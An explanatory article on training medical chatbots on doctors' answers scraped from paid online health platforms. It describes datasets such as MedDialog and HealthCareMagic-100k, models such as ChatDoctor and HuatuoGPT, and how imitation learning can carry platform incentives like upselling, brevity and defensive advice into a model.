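# Training medical AI on the answers of doctors at paid online health platforms

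## Paid health platforms and models trained on their doctors' answers

An online health platform is a website or app where a patient types a medical question and a doctor writes back, usually for a fee. Many platforms let anyone read past questions and answers, and since about 2020 researchers have copied them by the million to train medical chatbots. Each chatbot uses a language model, a program that produces text by predicting it one small piece at a time. Training makes the model more likely to write what the doctor wrote. An answer used this way is called a demonstration, and the doctor who wrote it is called the demonstrator.

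The doctors wrote their answers on a commercial site to earn a fee, or a reputation that might bring in fees later, rather than to train a model. A platform incentive is anything in the platform's pay, ratings, rules or sales goals that gives a doctor a reason to answer a particular way. The question is whether a model that copies the answers also picks up the effects of those incentives and, if so, what anyone should do about it.

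### What patients pay and what doctors receive

The best-known English data come from two Indian companies, HealthCareMagic and iCliniq. HealthCareMagic started with doctors on its own staff. MediaNama (2009) reported that it employed 34 doctors in early 2009, that users reached them by phone or live chat, and that calls through a mobile partner cost 8 to 10 rupees a minute. By 2012 the company had a network of more than 3,500 physicians in ten countries and took written questions. In a Wall Street Journal test that August, *A Doctor's Visit Without the Cold Stethoscope*, the price was $9.99 for a general physician and $25 for a specialist, with two or three free follow-up questions. The page for the company's app, *Ask a Doctor*, later advertised more than 15,000 doctors and answers "in minutes".

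Neither the app page nor HealthCareMagic's help page on prices, *How much do I pay to ask a Question to Doctor?* (2013), gives the doctor's share of the fee. How doctors were paid matters because those paid per answer have more reason to hurry than those on a salary. The company may also have changed how it paid doctors when it moved from a small staff to a large network.

iCliniq is more open about its pitch to doctors. On its website iCliniq invites them to "Monetize your free time by answering patient queries" and to build an "online brand presence". Patients pay $19.99 for a written query, or $29.99 to have it fast-tracked, and each paid query includes one free follow-up. The first query costs nothing. Dhruv k, writing for the company on an entrepreneurs' forum, explained that the free query was there to build trust, that iCliniq paid the doctor "a small incentive" for answering it, and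 that patients then paid for what came after. So the doctor's reply to a newcomer also served as a sample of the product. The same post described a legal precaution: the company told patients to treat every answer as a second opinion, in order to protect itself and its doctors.

Haodf, also known as Good Doctor Online, opened in China in 2006 and works on a much larger scale. Wang, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Enterprise-led internet healthcare provision in China*, collected its consultation records from January 2008 to December 2022 and counted 149,890 doctors and 40,462,801 consultations. The median price was 49 yuan, and the middle half of prices ran from 15 to 100 yuan. The median rose with rank, from 9 yuan for doctors with a primary title to 29 for the intermediate grade and 50 for senior doctors, who gave about three-quarters of all consultations.

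Doctors on Haodf set their own prices and answer in their spare time, and most of them earn little from it. Li, Yan and Song (2019), in *Provision of Paid Web-Based Medical Consultation in China*, examined the 88,308 doctors who offered paid consultations there in September 2017. On average, they charged 32.3 yuan and saw 0.38 patients a day. Multiplying the two gives roughly 12 yuan a day before any platform cut, which understates the average income because the more expensive doctors also saw more patients. But a third of the doctors had seen no patients in the previous six months. A large sample of Haodf answers therefore mostly reflects the habits of a busy minority, to whom the money is most likely to matter.

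Haodf patients pay before they can write to the doctor, and they can add a gift. *Impact of the Price of Gifts From Patients on Physicians' Service Quality* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2020) found gifts on sale for 1 to 200 yuan, although China forbids doctors to accept gifts from patients in ordinary clinics. In its sample of 141 diabetes doctors, more expensive gifts were associated with longer answers. It is unclear which caused which, since a patient who has received a long answer may well feel more generous.

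Gifts also work as advertising. *A Systematic Review of Online Medical Consultation Research* (Shen, Li and Chen, 2024) covers 75 studies and describes a loop in which a patient chooses a doctor, receives the service and leaves a review, which the next patient reads before choosing. Future patients can see thank-you letters, virtual gifts, star ratings, the number of people a doctor has treated and a score the website computes from the doctor's activity. One study in the review found that gifts, which cost the giver money, swayed patients' choices more than free thank-you notes did. Prompt replies also raise patients' opinion of the service. Patients can judge speed and courtesy fairly well but are much less able to judge a diagnosis, so a doctor who wants good ratings has a more immediate reason to work on speed and courtesy.

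### How public answers became datasets

MedDialog was the first of the large collections. A group at the University of California San Diego assembled it by scraping, which means using a program to visit web pages and save their text. Zeng, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *MedDialog*, took their Chinese conversations from Haodf and their English ones from iCliniq and HealthCareMagic. The collection had 1.1 million Chinese conversations in a preprint from earlier the same year, *MedDialog* (2020), and 3.4 million in the version presented that November.

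The Chinese conversations average 3.3 turns, and the longest has 198. Every English conversation has exactly two turns, one question and one answer, so anything patients and doctors settled in follow-up messages is missing.

The English platforms probably did not agree to any of this. The *Dataset Card for MedDialog* from Hugging Face, a company that hosts datasets and models for download, notes that the terms of both iCliniq and HealthCareMagic prohibit scraping. The websites keep the copyright to the conversations.

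In March 2023 a team led from the University of Texas Southwestern Medical Center released two more English datasets along with a chatbot called ChatDoctor. For *ChatDoctor*, Li, Li and colleagues (2023) gathered about 100,000 conversations from HealthCareMagic for training and about 10,000 from iCliniq for testing. They preferred real conversations because patients describe symptoms casually, and they expected invented dialogues to be too specific and too uniform. They automatically discarded very short conversations from the HealthCareMagic set, removed answers with errors by hand, deleted identifying details and corrected the grammar with software. None of these steps targeted sales text or needless referrals. Discarding the short conversations also makes HealthCareMagic's doctors look somewhat more forthcoming in the dataset than they were on the site.

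| Dataset | Platform | Size | Compiled by |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedDialog, Chinese | Haodf | 3,407,494 conversations, 2010–2020 | Zeng and colleagues, 2020 |
| MedDialog, English | iCliniq and HealthCareMagic | 257,332 conversations, 2008–2020 | Zeng and colleagues, 2020 |
| HealthCareMagic-100k | HealthCareMagic | about 100,000 conversations | Li and colleagues, 2023 |
| iCliniq-10k | iCliniq | about 10,000 conversations | Li and colleagues, 2023 |

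Many of the available doctor–patient datasets come from online consultation platforms, according to the survey *Large Language Model Benchmarks in Medical Tasks* (2024). *Building a Chinese Medical Dialogue System* (2024) used data scraped from Quick Doctor, a site with more than 100 million entries, partly because its questions and replies are public and so easy to collect. Older datasets also remain in circulation. *DPF-CM* (2025), a paper on building Chinese medical models, lists 54,400 dialogues under the name MedDiag, apparently a sample of MedDialog. Hugging Face's *Medical Instruction Tuning Datasets* (2024) includes a public copy of HealthCareMagic-100k with about 112,000 rows, and the page for a later model, Hugging Face's *chatdoctor-mistral-lora*, links to the same copy.

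### From one answer to a trained model

In a sample conversation from the Haodf data on Hugging Face, the parent of a 22-month-old writes that a swelling appears near the child's genitals when the child cries and disappears when the child is calm. A private clinic has called it a hernia. The parent asks whether surgery is unavoidable, how likely the hernia is to heal by itself, how risky an operation would be at this age, and how hard the recovery is. The doctor replies in one sentence that the earlier ultrasound is unclear, the swelling may be a hydrocele (a collection of fluid), and the parent can come to the doctor's own hospital for another scan.

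To turn this conversation into a training example, a program labels who wrote each message, then uses the parent's message as the input and the doctor's reply as the target. In a longer conversation, each of the doctor's replies becomes the target of a separate example, with everything before it as the input. Zeng and colleagues got about 4.5 million examples from 2.7 million conversations this way.

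The next step is usually fine-tuning, the further training of an existing language model on a chosen set of examples. The model has already learned general language from a very large body of text. During fine-tuning, it receives the parent's message and assigns a probability to each possible next piece of the reply. The training procedure then adjusts the model's internal numbers to make the doctor's words slightly more probable. After many thousands of these adjustments, the model tends to answer messages from other parents with the kind of reply these doctors wrote.

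Li and colleagues began with LLaMA-7B, a Meta model that is small by present standards, and first trained it on 52,000 general instructions to give it basic conversational skill. They then trained it on the HealthCareMagic conversations, which took three hours on six processors. They evaluated the resulting model, ChatDoctor, by how closely its replies matched those of iCliniq's doctors, so platform doctors wrote both the training answers and the reference answers for the test.

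Fine-tuning of this kind is a form of imitation learning, which trains a model to give the answer a demonstrator gave, without information about the answer's purpose. The record of the parent's question contains an identifier, a web address and the conversation. It has no field for the fee, the doctor's rating or whether the child turned out to have a hernia. The training target also includes courtesies. In the consultation that Zeng and colleagues print as their example, the doctor opens by thanking the patient for their trust, so a model trained on it learns to reproduce the thanks as well as the diagnosis.

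Developers' choices can also change what the model copies. Zeng and colleagues cut off every target response at 100 Chinese characters for one of their models. If that model gave short answers, the doctors' writing would only partly explain why.

### Upselling, brevity and defensive advice

The dispute over this kind of training concerns three behaviours. Upselling is steering a patient towards a further paid consultation, product or service. Brevity is giving a short answer with little explanation. Defensive advice is a vague answer, referral or other advice given to protect the adviser from blame rather than to help the patient.

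The reply about the child's swelling could be an instance of the first two, or it could equally be good medicine, and the text alone does not settle which. It directs the parent to a scan at the doctor's own hospital and answers none of the parent's four questions. But if the first scan was unclear, a second one is a sensible request, and there is little point in discussing the risks of hernia surgery before anyone knows whether the child has a hernia.

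Defensive advice is even harder to recognise, because whether advice is defensive depends on the doctor's reason for giving it. In one of the iCliniq conversations that Li and colleagues reproduce, a patient with a cold and a one-sided headache is afraid of a brain tumour. The doctor explains why a sinus infection is much more likely, then lists CT scans of the sinuses and brain at the end. The doctor may have included the brain scan for self-protection, out of ordinary caution about a patient they could not examine, or to calm the patient.

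Knowing how a case turned out helps only a little in judging a doctor's answer. In the Wall Street Journal's test, the HealthCareMagic doctor looked at a photograph of a rash, suspected a parasite, and recommended over-the-counter medicine and an in-person visit to a doctor for antibiotics. A dermatologist later traced the rash to lime juice and sunlight and said it would clear up on its own, which it did. The referral was unnecessary, but it was reasonable for a doctor who suspected an infection and worked for a service that did not issue prescriptions.

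There are broadly three views on training models on doctors' answers from paid platforms. The first is that practising doctors' answers are worth copying because they contain clinical judgement and experience of real patients that are hard to get elsewhere. The second is that a model trained to copy these answers also copies the behaviour that the platform's incentives encourage, so it upsells, cuts answers short and gives defensive advice to people who have never used the platform. The third is that what patients are eventually told depends more on the incentives of the operator, the company that trains or runs the model and earns money from its use, than on those of the doctors who wrote the answers.

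## The case for copying practising doctors

Much of a doctor's skill lies in working from a patient's own description towards a diagnosis, and few kinds of text besides real consultations record how doctors do this. A language model can learn medical facts from textbooks, treatment guidelines and exam questions, but those sources present symptoms already sorted into medical terms. Someone writing to a doctor online may say only that their stomach hurts. A record of the consultation includes the patient's wording, the questions the doctor asked in reply, and the point at which the doctor had heard enough to name a likely cause.

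*HuatuoGPT, towards Taming Language Model to Be a Doctor* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) illustrates the point with two replies to a patient with a stomach ache. ChatGPT, OpenAI's general chatbot, offered sympathy, a list of possible causes, and advice to rest, try a hot-water bottle or antacids, and see a doctor if the pain got worse. The doctor asked where the pain was, how bad it was and how long it had lasted, then asked about other symptoms and the previous night's dinner. On hearing that the patient had vomited and had eaten crayfish, the doctor said acute gastroenteritis was very likely, but then mistakenly blamed snail noodles, which the patient had not mentioned. ChatGPT in the spring of 2023 would not diagnose or prescribe and, according to Zhang and colleagues, never asked questions, so it had little to base specific advice on.

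Some practising doctors make a similar argument. 迟 and 潘, urologists at Renji Hospital in Shanghai who helped build a urology chatbot with the payment company Alipay, wrote in 2025 that general models answer basic medical questions fluently but do much worse in real clinical situations. They wanted developers to add doctors' experience to textbook knowledge as explicit decision paths. They also wanted doctors to select and correct the records before developers trained any model on them, which is more demanding than training on answers copied from a website.

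A developer who leaves out doctors' answers has to train on something else, often text from another language model, which has faults of its own. Doctors' answers are worth copying if they add something that the substitute lacks and if their faults are small or fixable. A supporter of this view can therefore accept that platform doctors are sometimes wrong, and even that they don't usually write good answers.

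The argument fits some datasets much better than others. Haodf's conversations include the doctor's questions and the patient's replies, while MedDialog's single-answer English conversations give a model no examples of how a doctor uses a patient's reply to a question.

### Measuring likeness to a doctor

In 2023, Li and colleagues made an early attempt to put the idea into practice by fine-tuning LLaMA-7B on HealthCareMagic-100k. The resulting model, ChatDoctor, is now mainly of historical interest. To test it, they gave patients' questions from iCliniq to both ChatDoctor and ChatGPT, then compared the chatbots' answers with the doctors' answers.

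The test needed a way to compare two pieces of free text. Li and colleagues chose BERTScore, which looks for similar meaning rather than identical wording. An older language model, BERT, converts each word in both texts into a list of numbers that depends on the words around it, so that "tablet" and "pill" get similar lists. The program measures how similar two words are by the cosine of the angle between their lists, which is 1 when the lists point the same way. It then matches each word in the chatbot's answer with the most similar word in the doctor's, and the average of these similarities is the precision. For recall, it starts from each word in the doctor's answer and looks for the best match in the chatbot's. A combined score, F1, balances the two:

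F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

Precision falls when the chatbot adds material the doctor did not include, and recall falls when it omits material the doctor included.

| | ChatGPT | ChatDoctor |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | 0.8370 | 0.8444 |
| Recall | 0.8445 | 0.8451 |
| F1 | 0.8406 | 0.8446 |

ChatDoctor scored higher than ChatGPT on all three measures. The gaps are too consistent to be chance, but the 0.004 difference in F1 is small compared with the variation between answers, which was about 0.014. Nearly all of that difference comes from precision. ChatDoctor covered hardly more of what the doctors wrote than ChatGPT did, but it added less that they had not written. Better medical knowledge could produce that pattern, but so could writing shorter answers in a doctor's style.

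The sample answers give a better idea of what ChatDoctor had learned. For the patient with a cold and a one-sided headache, it named sinusitis, as the iCliniq doctor had, while ChatGPT suggested a tension headache or migraine. Another patient felt a sharp pain in the back during a shoulder press and asked whether to go to urgent care. ChatGPT recommended going. ChatDoctor said the patient had probably strained a muscle and would recover in a few days, and the iCliniq doctor thought much the same. But the doctor also told the patient to get immediate help if the pain interfered with breathing, and ChatDoctor left that out.

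In a third case, a patient in a jungle with a history of retinal detachment had suddenly lost clear vision in one eye. The doctor told the patient to rush to an emergency department, while ChatDoctor recommended seeing an ophthalmologist "soon". ChatDoctor's answers committed to a diagnosis as readily as the doctors' did, which supporters of this view value, but in both these cases they were less careful about the exceptions. A missing warning barely lowers an averaged similarity score, even when the warning is the most important sentence in the answer.

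Under this score, the doctor's answer also counts as correct in every respect, including the invitation to consult a specialist online that ends three of the four iCliniq answers Li and colleagues print. ChatDoctor's most striking wins over ChatGPT came from a separate feature that looked up relevant text in sources such as Wikipedia, not from copying doctors. This feature let it answer questions about mpox, then a new name for monkeypox, and about a drug approved in March 2023.

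A model's answers can become more similar to reference answers without becoming noticeably better. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *When Metrics Disagree*, fine-tuned a Llama-2 model on 5,000 medical dialogues and found that its answers shared significantly more words and phrases with the reference answers than before. They then had GPT-4, a stronger model from OpenAI, rate the original and fine-tuned models' answers to 20 questions without being told which model had written each one. GPT-4 rated the original model slightly higher for accuracy, detail, helpfulness and relevance, though none of the differences was statistically significant. Because ChatGPT had written the training dialogues, the experiment gives reason for caution about similarity scores but is not evidence about the quality of doctors' answers.

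### Combining doctors' answers with a chatbot's

The research behind HuatuoGPT, a Chinese medical model from a team in Shenzhen, is better evidence for this view, partly because Zhang and colleagues were frank about the weaknesses of doctors' answers. In a preliminary study, they found that models trained only on doctor–patient exchanges followed instructions poorly and gave replies that were short, badly presented and "sometimes uninformative". They attributed the doctors' brevity to a lack of time, and added in a footnote that ChatGPT does not need to save time.

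They therefore combined doctors' answers with distilled data, meaning training examples written by another language model, in this case ChatGPT.

| Type of example | Who wrote the answers | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Single instruction and answer | ChatGPT | 61,400 |
| Single question and answer | Doctors | 69,768 |
| Conversation | ChatGPT, with a second ChatGPT as the patient | 68,888 |
| Conversation | Doctors | 25,986 |

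Doctors supplied 42% of these 226,042 examples but only 27% of the conversations, the examples most likely to teach a model to ask questions. A language model rewrote the doctors' answers to make them fuller and friendlier before they were used for training.

Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned a general model of about 7 billion parameters, Bloomz, on the mixture and then added a second stage of training. The fine-tuned model wrote several answers to the same question, and another language model, such as ChatGPT, scored them. From these scores they trained a reward model, which is a model that scores answers so that developers can train another model towards high-scoring ones. HuatuoGPT then wrote new answers, the reward model scored each of them, and the training procedure made the high-scoring kinds more likely. The full reward was:

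r = r_RM − 0.05 × D_KL(π ‖ π₀)

Here r_RM is the reward model's score, π is the current HuatuoGPT, and π₀ is HuatuoGPT at the start of this stage. D_KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far π has moved from π₀. The program estimates it by taking the logarithm of how much more likely each answer has become. If an answer is now ten times as likely as at the start, the logarithm is about 2.3 and the deduction about 0.12. The deduction discourages the model from abandoning what it learned in fine-tuning for odd phrasings that happen to score well.

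The scoring model's instructions determine which answers the reward favours. Zhang and colleagues write that the model scored answers on how informative and coherent they were and on whether they were consistent with the real doctor's diagnosis. The instructions they print are narrower. They present the doctor's reply as the "standard answer" and ask for a mark from 1 to 10 based on accuracy, conciseness and similarity to that reply. So HuatuoGPT was first trained to imitate doctors' answers and then given a higher reward for answers that resembled them. If a doctor had been evasive, an equally evasive answer could earn a good mark.

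Doctors then compared HuatuoGPT with other models without knowing which model had written which answer. On 100 single questions, they preferred HuatuoGPT to ChatGPT 52% of the time and to GPT-4 10.5% of the time. In 50 longer consultations, in which ChatGPT played the patient, they preferred HuatuoGPT to ChatGPT 58% of the time. With so few comparisons, both leads over ChatGPT could easily be due to chance.

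When GPT-4 marked answers to the same 100 questions, HuatuoGPT beat ChatGPT on diagnosis, by 7.90 to 7.55, but lost on treatment plans, by 7.45 to 8.30, and on medical advice, by 7.25 to 8.05. This fits the argument for copying doctors, since one would expect roughly these results from a model that had learned from people who commit to a diagnosis and then explain little. However, there were only ten questions of each type.

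The heavy loss to GPT-4 is harder to reconcile with this view. GPT-4 was a general model, and such models have since improved a great deal. In 2023, copying consultations already looked like a weak way to build the best all-round medical adviser. It is more plausible as a way to teach particular habits.

### What each kind of data taught

The best evidence about habits comes from an ablation, an experiment in which researchers remove one component at a time to see what each contributes. Zhang and colleagues trained one version of HuatuoGPT only on the doctors' data and another only on the distilled data, then asked both the same questions. In their published example, a patient with small blisters on the palms and peeling fingertips asks what the disease is and whether to go to hospital.

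The reply from the version trained on doctors' data contained only a suggestion of eczema or contact dermatitis and questions about whether the blisters itched and whether other areas of skin had similar symptoms. The version trained on distilled data also suggested eczema, but it recommended going to hospital for a definite diagnosis and added five tips, including keeping the hands dry, drinking more water and reducing stress. Zhang and colleagues concluded that the first version behaved like a doctor, though a brief one, and that the second was closer to a "non-doctor friend" who makes suggestions but avoids deciding.

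The experiment supports the view in two ways. The model trained on doctors' data asked questions, which is the habit supporters hoped a model would learn from doctors. Also, only the model that had seen no doctors' answers resorted to a referral. Developers would therefore not avoid defensive advice by replacing doctors with ChatGPT, whose makers had their own reasons for caution. However, the model trained on doctors' data gave short answers, which counts against the view.

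A further version of HuatuoGPT, trained on all four kinds of data but without the reward stage, asked the patient nothing. Zhang and colleagues suspected that the ChatGPT examples had outweighed the doctors' ones. After the reward stage, the model asked how long the symptoms had lasted, whether there was pain or fever, and whether the patient had any allergies. Mixing the two kinds of data can therefore remove the habit of asking questions, which the doctors' data was meant to supply, and a developer may need a separate reward to restore it. The finished model also gave a more specific diagnosis, a blistering form of eczema, but wrongly told the patient that a virus causes it.

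The experiment is only suggestive, because it compares sample answers and does not count how often each version asked questions or made referrals. The result is also hard to interpret because the language model that rewrote the doctors' answers was instructed to ask for more information when it could not make a clear diagnosis. Some of the questions that HuatuoGPT learned to ask may therefore not have come from doctors.

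### Copies of named doctors

In China, developers have since moved from copying doctors in bulk to copying individual, named doctors. The largest collection is on Afu, a health app from Ant Group, the financial technology company behind Alipay. Ant also bought Haodf (TechNode Global, *Ant Group to connect 280,000 doctors on Haodf healthcare platform*, 2025). The app launched in June 2025 under its English name, AQ, with AI copies of almost 200 doctors (Chen, *Chinese Fintech Giant Ant Launches AI Health Assistant*, 2025). By November 2026 it had copies of more than 2,000 (姚, *医生有了AI分身，看病会不一样吗*, Economic Daily, 2026). JD Health, the medical arm of an online retailer, has more than 1,500 copies of specialists from leading hospitals (杨, *AI赋能千行百业一线观察│AI诊疗（上）*, 2026).

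Copying one respected specialist avoids an obvious problem with datasets like HealthCareMagic-100k, which mix the work of good, hurried and careless doctors. Mao Hongjing, a sleep specialist and deputy head of a Hangzhou hospital, was among the first to be copied. Caixin's *What’s Standing in the Way of China’s Medical AI Agents?* (2026) describes patients who reach Mao's clinic after trying a series of unsuitable sleeping medicines, without anyone having properly investigated the depression, anxiety or sleep apnoea behind their insomnia. A chatbot that had learned to ask Mao's questions might catch some of these causes earlier. Chen reported that Ant made the copy using 100 hours of Mao's conversations with patients, together with medical literature and guidelines.

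Alipay's Hangzhou company and Mao's hospital jointly hold a patent that describes one way to do such training, though it is not necessarily the method behind Afu (Zhang, Mao and colleagues, 2026, *Training method and system for medical dialogue model*). Software transcribes recorded conversations, separates the speakers and removes identifying details, and a language model corrects errors and medical terms. Another language model then adds a rationale to the doctor's replies, covering what the patient has said so far, which conditions could explain it, what information is missing and why the next question follows. The developer fine-tunes a general model on these expanded conversations, which give it far more than the bare answers ChatDoctor received. But because a language model reconstructs the rationale, the doctor may have asked the question for some other reason.

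The main benefit doctors report is reaching more patients. Mao told the Economic Daily that a year of practice used to mean at most 10,000 patient visits, while the copy had served 3.68 million people in a year, or about 10,000 a day. Fan Haining, who runs a hospital in Qinghai, on the Tibetan plateau, described herders who ride motorcycles for more than ten hours in winter to see a doctor about what may be a minor problem. For Duan Tao, a Shanghai obstetrician, the appeal is having fewer repetitive questions to answer. Duan said in Yicai's *Ant Afu Has Become China's Top AI Health Management App* that about 70% of patients' questions concern basic matters of pregnancy. By then, Duan's copy had handled 160,000 consultations.

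These figures measure use, not whether the advice was right or whether anyone slept better. Afu's copies also do less than the argument for copying doctors would suggest. 姚 reported that they offer health education but do not diagnose or treat. A patient is therefore questioned in the specialist's manner but doesn't get a diagnosis. Yet the app's presentation encourages patients to expect the specialist's judgement. A BMJ blog post on medical ethics pointed out that the app shows the doctor's photograph and can simulate a phone call in the doctor's voice.

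### Accepting, editing and being right

Zijing, a system that grew out of Tsinghua University, deploys copies of doctors in hospitals. Its AI doctors first practise on millions of artificial patients, which the developers generate from medical guidelines and literature, and can complete more than 10,000 consultations a day. A copy starts imitating a particular doctor only after this general training, when it works beside the doctor and adapts to their way of questioning patients and writing records. According to 姚, nearly 200 doctors at nine hospitals have built copies of themselves this way. 马 (2026), in *多智能体协同生态系统将构建医生分身智能体*, reported that more than 40 doctors at one Beijing hospital were using the system regularly and that, judging by the time outpatient visits took, it had made them 30% more efficient.

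The developers judge a copy by how often the doctor accepts its output, how much of the work it covers, and how often the doctor edits what it writes. Qiao Yuchen, the company's chief product officer, told the Economic Daily that the aim was to match the doctor's values, clinical reasoning and attitude to risk. Qiao said that internal tests had gone well after several hundred cases, but that the copies still needed large-scale testing on clinical data.

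These measures are sensible for a tool that drafts a doctor's notes, since a draft that needs no editing saves time. They are flawed as measures of medical quality, because a system scores well by agreeing with the doctor, whether or not the doctor is right. Suppose a doctor makes the right decision in 90 cases out of 100. A perfect copy of the doctor repeats all ten mistakes and scores 100%, because the doctor accepts every suggestion. A system that makes the right decision in all 100 cases scores 90%, because the doctor still believes the ten wrong answers and changes those ten suggestions.

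Some real doctors would recognise a better suggestion and accept it. Others, short of time, would accept a poor one without reading it closely, which would raise the score even though the suggestion was poor. Neither behaviour would expose a habit that the doctor does not regard as a mistake. If a doctor routinely orders scans as protection against complaints, a copy that proposes the same scans will have a high acceptance rate because it matches the doctor's attitude to risk.

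Afu's developers use a similar figure. Users with skin problems can ask a hospital doctor to check the app's analysis of a photograph, and doctors agreed with the app more than 90% of the time in a trial period, according to 庄 (2026), in *“AI先看一遍，医生再帮把一道关”蚂蚁阿福上线“医生把关”*. But the doctors are reviewing the app's answer, and they reply in about two minutes, so this is not an independent second opinion. In a fairer test, doctors would assess the photograph without seeing the app's answer, and both conclusions would be compared with a biopsy or with how the condition turned out.

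Zijing's developers report one figure that depends on correct answers. Their AI doctors score above 96% on MedQA, a collection of medical exam questions. But an exam question provides the patient's history with the relevant details already selected, so a high score is weak evidence of how well a model would question a patient who says only that their stomach hurts.

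## The case that copied answers carry the platform's incentives

A model trained to copy thousands of doctors can learn bad habits, just as a model trained to copy one doctor can. On a paid platform, many of those doctors have the same incentive for their habits.

The argument is that doctors on a paid platform choose their replies partly for reasons other than the patient's benefit, and that imitation learning reproduces replies in the proportions in which doctors wrote them. The first claim needs evidence, but the second is close to a mathematical fact. If both are true, a model can acquire the effects of a platform's incentives even though no training example mentions them.

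### How a doctor chooses a reply

Health economists usually assume that doctors weigh their pay and the patient's benefit against the cost of providing care. Oxholm, Gyrd-Hansen and colleagues (2023), in *The link between physician motivation and care*, set out the standard formula, in which the cost includes lost leisure and each doctor has their own weights. Adapted to an online platform, with an extra term for the fear of blame, it has the doctor pick the reply with the highest value of:

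V = B + s × S − t × T − v × L

B is how much the reply helps the patient, S is the further sales it is likely to bring, T is the time it takes to write, and L is the risk that it leads to a complaint or lawsuit. The weights s, t and v measure how much the doctor cares about sales, time and the risk of complaints or lawsuits compared with the patient's benefit. If all three weights are zero, the doctor writes whatever is best for the patient. A higher s favours upselling, a higher t favours short replies, and a higher v favours defensive advice.

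The terms for sales and blame also have a basis in economics. *Physician behavior for “invisible” treatment* restates a model by the economist McGuire, in which doctors can earn more by persuading patients to buy extra care but dislike doing so. In the model, they keep doing it until the extra income no longer makes up for the discomfort. For blame, *The impact of EMTALA on medical malpractice framework models* describes a model by Michael Frakes in which patients can sue either because a doctor failed to treat them or because the treatment went wrong. Online, telling the patient to see someone else offers some protection against both.

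Doctors seem to differ a good deal in how they weigh their own gain against other people's. In *Physician Altruism and Spending, Hospital Admissions, and Emergency Department Visits*, Casalino, Kariv and colleagues (2024) asked 250 American doctors to divide real money between themselves and a stranger 25 times. They classed 45 as altruistic because these doctors clearly put more weight on the stranger's payoff than on their own. After adjusting for differences between patients and practices, they found that the altruistic doctors' patients had 38% fewer potentially preventable hospital admissions, though altruism may not have been the reason. In another experiment, reported in *Custom-made health-care*, about half the doctors mainly maximised their own profit, most of the others had mixed motives, and few maximised the patient's benefit alone.

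Neither experiment involved a health website, so neither shows what weights doctors on HealthCareMagic or Haodf use. But a dataset of answers from thousands of doctors very probably includes some who would answer the same patient differently.

### What training reproduces

For each training example, the fine-tuning procedure looks up the probability that the model gave to the doctor's actual reply and takes the negative logarithm. The result is a penalty. It is 0.69 if the model gave the reply a probability of one half, and 4.6 if it gave it one in a hundred. Training adjusts the model to make the average penalty as small as possible:

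loss = average of −log π(reply | question)

Here π(reply | question) is the probability the model gives to a reply after reading the question. With unlimited data and a flexible enough model, the loss is lowest when these probabilities match how often doctors gave each reply. This is because the loss is the sum of two parts. One depends only on how varied the doctors' replies are, so training cannot change it. The other is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the distributions of the doctors' replies and the model's, which is zero when the two match and positive otherwise.

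Suppose 44 of every 100 answers to some question contain a sales pitch. A model that assigns a 44% probability to a pitch has an average penalty of 0.69. A model that assigns only 5% has an average penalty of 1.35, almost twice as high, because it is penalized heavily on the 44 answers that contain one. Training would therefore push a model that rarely produces sales pitches to produce more of them.

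When many doctors contribute answers, the best possible imitator gives a weighted average of their replies:

π*(reply | question) = sum over doctors of P(doctor | question) × π_doctor(reply | question)

P(doctor | question) is the share of questions of a given kind that a particular doctor answered, and π_doctor is how often that doctor gives each reply. The doctor's fee, ratings and fear of complaints all affect π_doctor, but the model receives only the question and the reply.

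Researchers call such an influence a hidden confounder, which *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) defines as a variable that is present in the environment but missing from the recorded demonstrations. The expert may or may not know about it. Here the doctor knows the pay rules, but they are missing from the data the model learns from. Popular imitation methods are not designed for this situation. They assume that the learner can observe everything the expert used to decide, as Zhang, Kumor and Bareinboim (2022) point out in *Causal Imitation Learning with Unobserved Confounders*.

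The same mathematics supports the case for copying doctors. If most doctors recognise gastroenteritis when a patient describes vomiting after eating crayfish, a model that imitates them well will too. Training reproduces the effects of both clinical judgement and sales targets, because both shape the replies the model learns from.

The result describes the endpoint of training, but a particular model may stop well short of it. ChatDoctor began with habits from its earlier training and had only three hours of training on the doctors' conversations, so it may have ended up somewhere between those habits and the endpoint.

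### A worked example

All the numbers in this example are invented. Suppose doctors who depend on follow-up fees write 60% of the answers in a dataset and add a sales pitch to 70% of them. Salaried doctors write the other 40% and add a pitch to 5%. The overall rate is:

0.60 × 0.70 + 0.40 × 0.05 = 0.44

A model that matches the data therefore includes a sales pitch in 44% of its answers, even for users who have never visited the platform and even if its operator has nothing to sell. That is nearly nine times the rate among the salaried doctors whose answers it learned from.

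If fee-dependent doctors instead write 75% of the answers, the rate rises to 0.75 × 0.70 + 0.25 × 0.05, or about 54%, even though neither the doctors' behaviour nor the patients' needs have changed. A developer could cause such a shift without noticing, for instance by collecting answers only from a platform's most active doctors.

These rates assume that the model picks replies at random in proportion to their probabilities. A developer can instead set it to always give the most likely reply. If the only choice is whether to pitch, the model with a 44% rate then never pitches, while the model with a 54% rate always does. A modest change in the data can cause this switch, which happens when fee-dependent doctors write about 69% of the answers and the overall rate reaches 50%.

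Other features of the answers can matter too. Suppose fee-dependent doctors open 90% of their answers with a friendly greeting, and salaried doctors only 10%. Within each group, doctors are as likely to pitch after a greeting as without one. In the original mix, where fee-dependent doctors write 60% of the answers, the four kinds of answer then have these shares:

| | With a pitch | Without a pitch |
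|---|---|---|
| With a greeting | 38% | 20% |
| Without a greeting | 6% | 36% |

A greeting appears in 58% of answers, and 38% of all answers contain both a greeting and a pitch. About 66% of answers with a greeting contain a pitch, compared with about 14% of those without one and 44% overall. A language model can use the greeting as a sign of which kind of doctor is writing, even though the greeting doesn't cause the pitch.

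The opening of a model's answer affects what it writes next. If an operator made the model open every answer with a friendly greeting, the share of answers with a sales pitch could rise from 44% to 66%, without anyone having asked for more selling. A model that always picks the likeliest next step would pitch every time, even though most answers in its training data contain no pitch. It would greet the patient because 58% of those answers do, and then pitch because 66% of the answers with a greeting do.

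### Learning from the wrong cue

de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine (2019), in *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning*, studied this kind of mistake in models that learn to drive or play games by watching an expert. In their main illustration, two models learn from the same recordings of a human driver. One can see the dashboard, where a light comes on whenever the driver brakes, and it learns to brake when the light is on. This works well on the recordings but fails on the road, because the light stays off until the model has already braked. The other model has the dashboard covered, learns to brake for pedestrians, and drives well with less information.

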